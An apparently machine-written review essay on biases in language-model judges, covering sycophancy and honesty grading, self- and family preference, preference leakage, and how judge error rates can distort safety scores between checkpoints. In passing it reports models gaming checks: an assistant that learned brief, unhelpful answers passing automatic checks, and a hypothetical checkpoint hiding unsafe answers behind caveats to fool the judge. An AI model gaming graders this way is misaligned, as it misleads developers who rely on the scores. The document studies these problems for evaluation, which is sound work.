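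Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, score sycophancy and emotional support separately over 500 simulated conversations. Under their rubric, a model also fails if it refuses to change its mind when the user presents good evidence. When the researchers told models to prioritise accuracy, the models tended to become cold and dismissive, which would have looked like an improvement if only sycophancy had been scored.

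Language-model judges agree with people on whether an answer is sycophantic about as well as people agree with each other. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o matched the majority label on 81.5% of 300 answers, while pairs of human annotators agreed 75.2% of the time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found higher agreement between its judge and people than between people. The degree of sycophancy is harder to score. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), human raters had an average kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.21 on a five-point scale. That paper's judge never wrongly called an answer sycophantic, but it missed three of the nine sycophantic answers.

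Zhou and colleagues varied the tone while keeping the content fixed, which none of those three checks did. They made the worse answer in each pair more agreeable or flattering, and this overturned 8.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 14.8% of o4-mini's.

### Factuality graders and "I don't know"

Besides "correct" and "incorrect", graders for factuality and hallucination usually have a third label for answers that don't attempt the question. One widely used grading prompt comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. The version reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) allows hedging if the response contains the full correct answer and nothing false, but counts a hedged wrong answer as wrong. A grader that follows these rules doesn't penalize hedging, but it doesn't reward well-placed hedges either.

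The boundary with "not attempted" is less clear. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, graded each answer ten times with a lot of randomness and read the ones with the least consistent grades. Soft refusals and hedges were a recurring problem. Under their revised prompt, an answer that lists several possibilities counts as not attempted unless it eventually commits to one. Without this rule, a model could get credit by listing guesses until one was right.

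Even with perfect grading, a metric can favour guessing. These results are percentages from the revised benchmark. The "wrong" column is 100 minus the other two outcomes.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct when attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the overall percentage correct and the percentage correct when attempted. Claude Opus 4 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but its F1 was little more than half as high. F1 is reasonable for a benchmark of factual recall, since a model that declines most questions isn't much use, but it would be misleading as an honesty score. Claude's high rate of declining also doesn't prove that it knew its limits, because it was still wrong on nearly half of the questions it attempted.

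Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that giving no credit for "I don't know" encourages models to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave none. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language-model judge, and its rubric may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer.

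### A checkpoint that learns to admit uncertainty

In an invented example, an old checkpoint answers all 100 questions in a test, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. A new checkpoint says "I don't know" to 30 of them, of which the old one got 5 right and 25 wrong, and gives the same answers as the old one to the rest. False answers fall from 40 to 15, but accuracy also falls, from 60% to 55%. If a developer reports accuracy as honesty, the new checkpoint looks less honest.

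Judge bias can widen the gap. Suppose the new checkpoint also hedges 20 of its 55 correct answers, and the judge rejects a fifth of those hedged answers because of the hedge, which is close to GPT-4o's drop in EMBER. Its score falls to 51%. With unbiased grading and a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the old checkpoint would score 20 points and the new one 40.

A model can raise its accuracy on attempted questions by answering only the easiest ones, so *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports this measure alongside overall accuracy and the share of questions the model didn't attempt.

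Vagueness can also raise an honesty score. MASK counts noncommittal phrases such as "some people say" as evasion rather than lying, and its honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies. If a new checkpoint replaces lies with vague statements, its score rises even though it tells the truth no more often. Ren and colleagues also report the separate shares of honest, evasive and lying responses, so readers can see when this has happened.

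## Do judges favour answers from their own model family?

A restyling test can't easily measure self-preference, because an evaluator can't change who wrote an answer without also changing other features of it. This is partly why Zheng and colleagues couldn't determine whether GPT-4 was biased towards its own answers.

A judge may also show family preference, which is undue favour for the answers of related models, as when one version of Claude grades another. It is hard to show that the favour is undue. GPT-4o may score its own answers above those of a small Mistral model because it is biased or because its answers are better. Subtracting human scores from the judge's scores isn't enough to show bias towards its own answers, since the judge may score every model's answers too high.

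### Adjusting for quality with human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, address both problems with one regression:

judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × (own answer) + λ × (relative's answer) + η + error

Here α is a constant, δ is the judge's general leniency, and β is how closely its scores follow the human ones. "Own answer" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the self-bias. "Relative's answer" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it and 0 otherwise, so λ is the family bias. The last term, η, accounts for differences between grading criteria. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the other.

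Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, for a total of 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators scored each answer on six criteria, including helpfulness, completeness and logical correctness. The same nine models then acted as judges.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores would predict. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B graded its own answers significantly more harshly than other models' answers, mainly when grading faithfulness to a source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

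The self-bias of the leading models was only about 0.02, but that could easily change the models' order because most of their average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0. Answer length doesn't explain the bias. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association practically disappeared once the regression included the human scores, and adding a separate length term left the bias estimates almost unchanged.

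The adjustment depends on the quality of the human scores. The annotators' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, partly because they rated nearly everything highly. If their scores miss real differences in quality, the regression corrects too little, and a strong model would then seem to favour itself and a weak one to mark itself down. The results partly fit that pattern, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were strong models for the time and Llama 3 8B was one of the weakest in the study. However, the estimates stayed similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from a model family not otherwise used in the analysis. With their 90% confidence intervals, one false positive among nine judges would be unsurprising.

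### Comparing a judge with a gold standard

A simpler design, from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, has a judge compare its own answers with another model's. Three models from other families (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) vote on the same pairs, and their combined verdict is the "gold" judgment. The bias measure is called the DBG score:

DBG score = win rate the judge gives itself − win rate the gold judges give it

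A positive score suggests self-preference. These are results for four judges, each comparing its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 500 AlpacaEval instructions.

| Judge | Win rate it gave itself | Win rate from gold judges | DBG score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
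| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |

Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers slightly more often than not, but the gold judges preferred them even more often, so this result doesn't suggest self-preference. The other three scores are positive but small. If a judge and the gold panel disagree on a quarter of 500 pairs, chance alone can produce a gap of about 4 points, so only the last score is a likely sign of bias. The judge with that score and QwQ-32B are both reasoning models, so the ability to reason at length doesn't seem to prevent self-preference.

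DBG scores for different pairs of models are hard to compare because the same bias can produce different scores, depending on how far apart the models are in quality. Chen and colleagues assume that an unbiased judge picks its own answer with probability logistic(δ), where δ is now the real difference in quality, and that a biased judge does so with probability logistic(δ + b), where b is the bias. With b = 0.2, the DBG score is 5 points if the two models are equally good but less than 1 point if δ is 3. QwQ-32B won so often that even a substantial bias would have added little to its win rate.

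Small judges had much higher DBG scores, with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct at 41.7 points and the 14B version at 2.1. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models are less biased, but a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones would produce the same result. A judge that guessed would give its own answers a win rate of 50%. If the gold judges gave them 8%, its DBG score would be 42 points without any favouritism. The regression in *Play Favorites* avoids this mistake because a judge that guesses has a β near zero, so its failure to follow the human scores neither raises nor lowers its measured bias.

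The gold judges are also only an approximation. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, they gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% from human annotators, but they agreed with the annotators on only 74 of the pairs.

The choice of reference can change the direction of the result. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the rating each judge gave itself on Arena-Hard with the average rating it got from the other judges. The differences ranged from +90% for GLM-4-Flash to −38% for GPT-4o. By this measure GPT-4o underrates itself, although it favoured itself when human scores were the reference. Perhaps the other judges overrated it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a consensus of judges can reflect a shared bias, which would make a judge without that bias look wrong.

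### Comparing different judges on the same answers

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) test whether a judge from a given model family scores that family's answers higher than other judges do. This method doesn't need a reference score. The judges all score the same answers, so answer quality can't explain any difference between them.

The experiment used open-weight models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which produced 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers, so the experiment measures only family preference. Ties and pairs where the judge's verdict changed when the order was reversed each count as half a win.

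| Family | Win rate from its own judge | Average win rate from the other three judges | Corrected family preference (points) | Naive family preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |

Comparing the win rate a judge gives its own family with the average it gives the other three confuses bias with answer quality. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so this measure makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look neutral. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers a win rate of 49.7%, but the other judges gave them 42.1%, which suggests that Yi's judge favours its own family.

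The algebra shows why the naive measure fails. The win rate that judge j gives family c can be written as

win rate = 0.5 + b + γ

where b is the general strength of family c and γ is any extra favour from this particular judge. Over the four families, b sums to zero, so the other three average −b/3. The same is true of γ, and therefore

naive measure = 4/3 × (b + γ)

corrected measure = 4/3 × γ

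The naive measure correlated at 0.95 with the families' strength, so it mostly reflected quality. The corrected average was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Repeating the analysis with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave 6.6 points.

A judge could still favour answers from its own model family for a good reason, such as recognising real merits that the other judges miss. To check this, two human annotators labelled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. On the pairs where the annotators agreed and all four judges had usable verdicts, adding the human verdict to a regression changed the same-family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. If family preference reflected quality that people can see, the coefficient should have fallen. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48), so they may have missed smaller differences.

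The judges were also very sensitive to answer order. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs overall, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Pairs with a changed verdict count as half a win for each side, which hides any family preference in them. Among pairs with a stable verdict, the family preference was 21.1 points, but Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a better estimate, because selecting stable pairs changes the mix of judges and questions.

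Llama's small preference seems to conflict with *Play Favorites*, which found none, but the confidence interval for Llama runs from 0.7 to 6.0 points, so the preference could be close to zero. The methods also differ. A judge that scores one answer at a time can give two good answers the same high mark, whereas these judges declared ties in only about 3% of comparisons and otherwise had to choose on some basis.

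### Judges that grade their own students

A judge can also be related to a model from a different family through training data. Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one, and the new model reproduces some of the existing model's patterns. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the existing model the generator and the new model its student. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a student because the judge is the generator or a model related to it.

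GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training so that the copies would not already have learned from another model's answers. The three models that wrote the training answers then judged the trained copies' answers in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

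As in *Who Judges Matters*, the measure compares the win rates that two judges give the same model. For each student, it is

(win rate from its own generator − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

and the preference leakage score is the average for the two students. For example, if each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own generator is the judge and 40% when the other generator is, the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

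| The two generators, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 hardly differed in how they judged each other's students, perhaps because they favour similar answers. On this evidence, leakage can be large, but using the same model as generator and judge doesn't always cause it.

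Further tests used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Judges still favoured a student of a student, with scores of 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions of the test, so the preference was almost as strong after a second round of training. When the judge was replaced by another model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, the score was 8.9%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%. Those two judges are less closely related to the generators, but they are also weaker, and a judge that makes more random errors will show less of any preference.

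The training method matters too. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the generators only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from, and to −2.7% when the student just saw a few of their answers in its prompt. Mixing in other training data also reduced the leakage, roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

Self-preference is a particular risk when comparing checkpoints. If both checkpoints belong to the judge's family, a constant preference raises both scores and largely cancels out. But if a developer trains only the later checkpoint on the judge's answers, that checkpoint can score higher without behaving any better. A judge from an unrelated family may not show the same gain.

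Li and colleagues tried to remove the bias from judgments of human-labelled answer pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. They measured the bias as the judge's error rate in the student's favour minus its error rate against the student. This difference was 17.8 points at first. Changing the judge's prompt (18.3) or paraphrasing the answers (18.7) didn't help, and step-by-step reasoning helped a little (15.6). Adjusting the scores with a bias estimate from separate data reduced the difference to 7.3.

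### Why would a judge favour its relatives?

Judges may favour their own text because they recognise it. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that linked self-preference to self-recognition. But preference leakage doesn't seem to require recognition. When asked whether an answer came from their own student, the three judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. With two answers to choose from, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%.

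A small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so their answers contained recognisable habits. Those habits could influence a judge even if it couldn't identify their source. Llama's 30% may even reflect a real difference that it attributed to the wrong student.

A second proposed mechanism is that judges favour familiar text. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and text that resembles its own output gets higher probabilities, or equivalently a lower perplexity. In *Who Judges Matters*, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

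Awuni and colleagues then added this predictability to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. The same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which means the odds advantage of sharing a family with the judge fell from about 35% to 12%. Predictability therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the statistical association with family.

They do not claim that this is 61% of the cause. Something else, such as a shared idea of what a good answer contains, could make text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. Coefficients in this type of regression can also shift when a new variable is added, even if that variable isn't a cause. The measurement covers only the first 400 characters of each answer. A better test would make an answer more or less predictable without changing its quality, and check whether the judge's verdict changes.

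Li and colleagues had another model remove stylistic habits from the students' answers while keeping the content. This lowered the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting habits lowered it to 9.8%. For the Llama and Gemini students, each change lowered the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Changing the choice of words made less difference. The preference therefore seems to come partly from style and formatting, and the rest may come from something in the content. Paraphrasing may have failed on the human-labelled pairs because a general paraphrase can leave the relevant habits in place.

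Chen and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. This reduced the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. The change for the larger model is too small to mean much. For the smaller one, the rewriting may have reduced the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which alone would lower the DBG score of a judge that often guesses. Chen and colleagues checked that the rewrites kept roughly the same meaning, but not whether they preserved the difference in quality.

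Researchers found that two Llama judges each gave more attention weight to the tokens in their own answers than the other judge did. Attention weight is how much each token counts in a model's internal calculations. This finding fits the idea that judges favour familiar text, but attention weights don't show what decided the verdict.

Shared training data is a third possible cause, and it probably works through the other two. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's DBG score against Qwen fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points, and Qwen's against Llama fell from 2.1 to 1.1, probably because the two models wrote more alike after training. In the preference leakage experiments, similarity increases bias instead, since training a student on a judge's text makes it write more like that judge. Shared data may not make judges fairer in general, because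 both models could now undervalue answers from models trained on different data.

### Do newer models do this, and does it affect safety scores?

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. An evaluator could use tasks like these to test self-preference directly, by showing a model its own output next to better human work and asking which is better.

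If the model chose its own output over better human work, the preference would be unjustified. It might do so because it favours its own output specifically, prefers any AI-written work to human work, or fails to see what made the human work better. Asking it to compare its output with that of other models of similar quality would help separate these possibilities.

There is much less evidence on safety and honesty than on general quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues left potentially harmful prompts out of their main dataset. In an extra analysis of older data, they found that GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 both favoured their own answers, but the published estimates combine five criteria, only one of which was harmlessness.

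Slightly more evidence exists on accuracy, which is related to honesty but not the same. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a larger self-bias for logical correctness than for most other criteria. Chen and colleagues had judges compare the truthfulness of answers to TruthfulQA questions and again found self-preference, which was closer to zero for the larger models. Neither result shows whether a judge would overlook deception by a model from its own family, because a false answer can be an honest mistake.

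Family preference may affect safety scores more when cases are less clear-cut. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and more on writing and programming. By analogy, family preference should rarely lead a judge to rate an obviously dangerous answer as safe, but it could matter for borderline advice, where judges already disagree about what counts as safe. An evaluator could test this by having judges from several families grade the same borderline answers and comparing their verdicts with human labels.

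## When does judge bias look like a change in a model's values?

A safety score can rise between two checkpoints because the judge makes different mistakes on the new checkpoint's answers, even if the model's values (loosely, the priorities that guide its behaviour) have not changed. A developer who sees the rise will probably conclude that training has changed those values. A short calculation shows when the judge's mistakes can raise the score.

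### Deriving the judged score

A pointwise judge can label an answer safe for two reasons. Either the answer is safe and the judge recognises this, which happens for a share θ × q1 of all answers, or the answer is unsafe and the judge misses the problem, which happens for a share (1 − θ) × (1 − q0). The judged score, p, is the sum:

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

This is another form of the equation from the first section. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses it to study comparisons between models.

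Call the old checkpoint A and the new one B. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, subtracting one score from the other leaves

p_B − p_A = J × (θ_B − θ_A)

where J is Youden's J, or q1 + q0 − 1. With q1 at 0.95 and q0 at 0.80, J is 0.75, so a true rise of 8 points appears as a rise of 6. If the true rate hasn't changed, the expected difference is zero, however harsh or lenient the judge is. A stable bias therefore shrinks a real change but can't create one. (A judge that did worse than chance would have a negative J and reverse the change.)

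The shrinkage can still hide a real improvement. At a J of 0.3, a 5-point gain appears as 1.5 points, and the developer needs roughly 11 times as many answers as with a perfect judge to detect it.

If the judge's error rates differ between the checkpoints, the difference has three parts:

p_B − p_A = J_B·Δθ + θ_A·Δq1 − (1 − θ_A)·Δq0

Each Δ is the new checkpoint's value minus the old one's. J_B·Δθ is the real change, shrunk by the judge's J on the new checkpoint. θ_A·Δq1 is the effect of the judge recognising more or fewer of the safe answers, and it has more weight when most answers are safe. The last term is the effect of the judge catching more or fewer of the unsafe answers. It has a minus sign because catching fewer of them raises the score.

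When θ and the error rates both change, the way the total change is split between them is partly a convention, since J_A and θ_B would also work as weights. The total is the same with either choice.

### From 80% to 86% with no change in safety

Suppose both checkpoints give safe answers 80% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of the safe answers from each. The new checkpoint has learned to surround its unsafe answers with warnings and careful caveats, without making them any less harmful. The judge used to catch 80% of unsafe answers and now catches 50%. For every 100 answers:

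| | Old checkpoint | New checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 80 | 80 |
| Safe answers the judge passes | 76 | 76 |
| Truly unsafe | 20 | 20 |
| Unsafe answers the judge passes | 4 | 10 |
| Judged score | 80% | 86% |

In the formula, Δθ and Δq1 are zero, and the last term is −0.2 × (−0.30) = +0.06. The old score of 80% happens to be correct because the four safe answers the judge fails cancel out the four unsafe ones it passes.

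With 1,000 answers from each checkpoint, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 2.7 to 9.3 points, so the increase would appear statistically significant. Using more prompts would narrow the interval but leave it centered on the wrong value. Correcting the new score with the old checkpoint's error rates would give 88%, which is even further from the true value.

The same change in the judge could also hide a decline. If the new checkpoint's true rate fell to 67%, its judged score would be about 80%, and the developer would report no change.

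A 30-point drop in specificity is large but not absurd, since HarmBench's judge lost 24 points when Eiras and colleagues rewrote answers as stories. Suppose a model that gives safe answers 90% of the time starts writing every answer as a story. At the error rates from that experiment, its score would rise by 6 to 10 points with three of the four judges and fall by about 6 with Llama Guard 3. Few models would switch entirely to stories, so these figures are a rough guide to what is possible.

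### Rare violations

Most answers from a well-trained model are safe, so its score depends heavily on the judge's sensitivity, q1, which is the rate at which the judge marks safe answers as safe. If 1% of answers contain a true violation and q1 falls by two percentage points, the score falls by 0.99 × 0.02, or 1.98 percentage points, which is about twice the violation rate.

If 100 of a model's 10,000 answers are violations, a judge that flags 90% of violations and 1% of safe answers will flag 90 violations and 99 safe answers, for an apparent violation rate of 1.9%. If a change in the model's style makes the judge flag 3% of safe answers instead, it will flag the same 90 violations and 297 safe answers. The apparent violation rate rises to 3.9%, although the model is as safe as before.

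Specificity matters much less here. If it fell from 0.90 to 0.60, the judge would miss four times as many violations, but the score would rise by only 0.3 points. A developer who mainly worries about missed harm may therefore overlook false alarms, which affect the score most. A specificity of 0.90 doesn't prevent them, because false alarms come from safe answers.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

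Fiedler's experiments include a real case in which different error rates reversed a result. On biology questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. But Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored it 11.5 points lower. Both judges' confidence intervals excluded zero.

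Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. With these figures in the formula, Gemma 3's real lead contributes less than half a point, and the differences in the judge's errors contribute about −13 points.

Fiedler doesn't establish why the judges had more trouble with Gemma 3. The model's wrong answers may have been harder to spot, or its writing may have misled the judges. Family preference doesn't explain the result, since the Gemma judge also underrated Gemma 3. The case shows that a reversal can happen, but it compares two different models on factual questions, so it is weak evidence of how often reversals happen between checkpoints in a safety test.

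The maths results are less dramatic but perhaps more relevant to checkpoints, which are often close in quality. Gemma 3's true lead was 0.3 points, but the judges scored it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind. Gemma 4's J was almost the same on both models (0.64 and 0.67). A similar J doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a judge can become more lenient without its J changing. If sensitivity rises by 5 points and specificity falls by 5, J stays the same and the score rises by 5 points at any true rate.

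### Why style matters more in pairwise judging

In pointwise judging with two labels, style affects the score only when it changes the label from safe to unsafe or the reverse, but in pairwise judging it can decide the verdict even when both answers are clearly safe or both are clearly unsafe.

Suppose two checkpoints both refuse the same 100 harmful requests, and the new one refuses more warmly. A pointwise judge gives each 100%. A pairwise judge should declare 100 ties, but *Who Judges Matters* found that some judges almost never declare a tie. If the judge picks the warmer refusal 60% of the time, the new checkpoint gets a 60% win rate, which looks like a clear improvement in safety.

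Fiedler notes that the equation for p also covers win rates. Here θ is the share of pairs in which people would choose the new checkpoint's answer, q1 is how often the judge agrees with them in those pairs, and q0 is how often it agrees in the rest. If people would choose each checkpoint half the time, q1 is 0.8 and q0 is 0.6, the new checkpoint's win rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%. It exceeds 50% only because the judge agrees with people more often when they prefer the new style.

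A model's values can appear to have changed even if this judge's bias stays constant. In pointwise judging, a constant error appears in both versions' scores and largely cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. A head-to-head comparison produces only one score, so a constant bias toward warm refusals directly affects the result.

Developers can instead compare each checkpoint with the same third model. This removes the effect of any style both checkpoints share, but not the effect of a style only the new checkpoint has, such as the added apologies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's win-rate test.

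Pairwise judging is still useful because it can pick up real differences that a safe-or-unsafe label misses, such as one refusal offering better help to someone in danger. Scores from 1 to 10 fall between these two methods. A judge might give a slightly preachy answer a 2 instead of a 1, and the average would move even though no answer had gone from safe to unsafe.

### What a false shift requires

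A pointwise score shows a false shift in values only if training changed the model's style, the judge responds to that style under the rubric in use, and the judge's error rates changed as a result. The safety judges described earlier barely responded to padding, so they would have given a wordier checkpoint about the same score.

Changes in the two error rates can also cancel out. If a confusing new format made the judge mark 2 more of every 100 safe answers as unsafe and 8 more of every 100 unsafe answers as safe, the score of a model that answers safely 80% of the time would stay the same.

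Error rates can also change for reasons other than style. In the earlier example, the judge catches 16 of the old checkpoint's 20 unsafe answers. Suppose it catches all 14 blatant ones but only 2 of the 6 subtle ones. If training makes the blatant ones safe, specificity drops from 80% to 33%, although the judge treats each type of answer exactly as before. The true rate rises from 80% to 94%, and the judged score from 80% to 93.3%. A developer who saw only the drop in specificity might dismiss a real improvement as judge bias.

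### Training for ability also changes style

Training can change a model's style even when developers don't target style. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, often from a verifier that checks whether an answer is correct. Several studies recorded how this affected answer length.

*Learning What to Change* (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B on educational tasks with automatically checked results. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on legal and financial questions, with other language models as verifiers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained copies of one small model with different rewards and prompts, then measured their answers to AlpacaEval's everyday instructions.

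| Study | Reward and training material | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning What to Change* | Automatic checks, educational tasks | 738 | 308 |
| *Where and What to Reward?* | Verifier | 668 | 434–440 |
| *Where and What to Reward?* | Reward model, maths prompts | 668 | 400 |
| *Where and What to Reward?* | Reward model, chat prompts | 668 | 729 |
| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* | Model verifiers, legal questions | about 1,900 | about 4,900 |
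| *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* | Model verifiers, financial questions | about 2,400 | about 4,900 |

Whether training makes answers longer or shorter depends on the details of the training. In *Where and What to Reward?*, the same type of reward shortened answers to everyday instructions when the model was trained on maths problems and lengthened them when it was trained on chat prompts. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, answers grew longer with every verifier, so the growth probably came from the shared training setup, which did little to keep the model close to its starting point.

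These changes can spread beyond the training task. After the educational training, Qwen's output was 17% to 39% shorter on seven of eight unrelated benchmarks and 2% longer on the eighth. Some of that output may be reasoning that a judge would never see, so the visible answers may have changed less in length.

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes two training methods that changed the length of a company's in-house assistant's answers in opposite directions. Training on pairs of better and worse answers made the assistant's answers about 1.5 times as long without improving how well it followed instructions, so the developers switched to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. That made the answers much shorter, because the model learned to give brief, unhelpful answers that passed the checks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a length penalty in the reward to keep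 answers from growing too long during training.

Training also changes the format of a model's answers, sometimes on purpose. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model left out the required answer line on 24% of Greek questions, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 2.5%. A grader that looks for that line could report a large gain in accuracy even if the model's conclusions had not changed.

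There is less evidence that training for ability changes how confident a model sounds. Rewards that penalise hedges create an incentive to drop them, as the section on honesty judges explained, but this doesn't show that models do so. Training can also change how models express confidence without much change in the length or factual accuracy of their answers. *LoVeC* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make models state how confident they were in their claims, and both measures stayed close to those of the comparison models.

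The resulting score changes may still be accurate, because a model's style and quality can change together. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for writing text that an earlier version of it rated as highly probable. The model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became very repetitive, so the fall in their rated quality from 3.98 to 1.91 was deserved.

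*Where and What to Reward?* comes closest to measuring how much style contributes to the difference between trained versions of a model. On Arena-Hard, a test of general quality, controlling for length and formatting modestly lowered the win rates of the versions trained on open-ended prompts, by 2.4 to 2.9 points, and left their ranking unchanged. These training studies show that training changes style, but they didn't measure a safety judge's error rates before and after training, so the size of any false shift in safety scores is unknown.

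### A gap between models that mostly came from the grader

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. On one of OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) manually reviewed a large sample of the errors and concluded that most of this gap came from the automatic grader.

The test used 60 prohibited requests, each in about 20 versions designed to get around a model's safeguards. The grader often made mistakes when a model declined in a nuanced way or redirected the user to something acceptable. In one case, a landlord wanted help concealing discrimination against tenants. The grader counted Sonnet 4's outright refusal as a success. It counted Opus 4's answer as a failure, though Opus 4 had listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained that the landlord had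 to apply them equally to everyone.

These errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. The grader's sensitivity in the formula was lower for safe answers written in Claude's style, so those models' scores fell further below their true rates.

The scoring method probably made the problem worse. The main score covers only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, presumably as the grader ranks them. With 1,200 attempts, that is 120. If a model resisted every attempt but the grader wrongly gave 24 of its answers the maximum harm score, an error rate of 2%, those 24 would make up a fifth of the 120 and the model would lose 20 points.

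OpenAI attributed only some of the differences to the grader. The grader also misgraded some answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but their results were still clearly weaker after the review. Among the four reasoning models, o3 resisted one common type of attempt noticeably better than the Claude models did.

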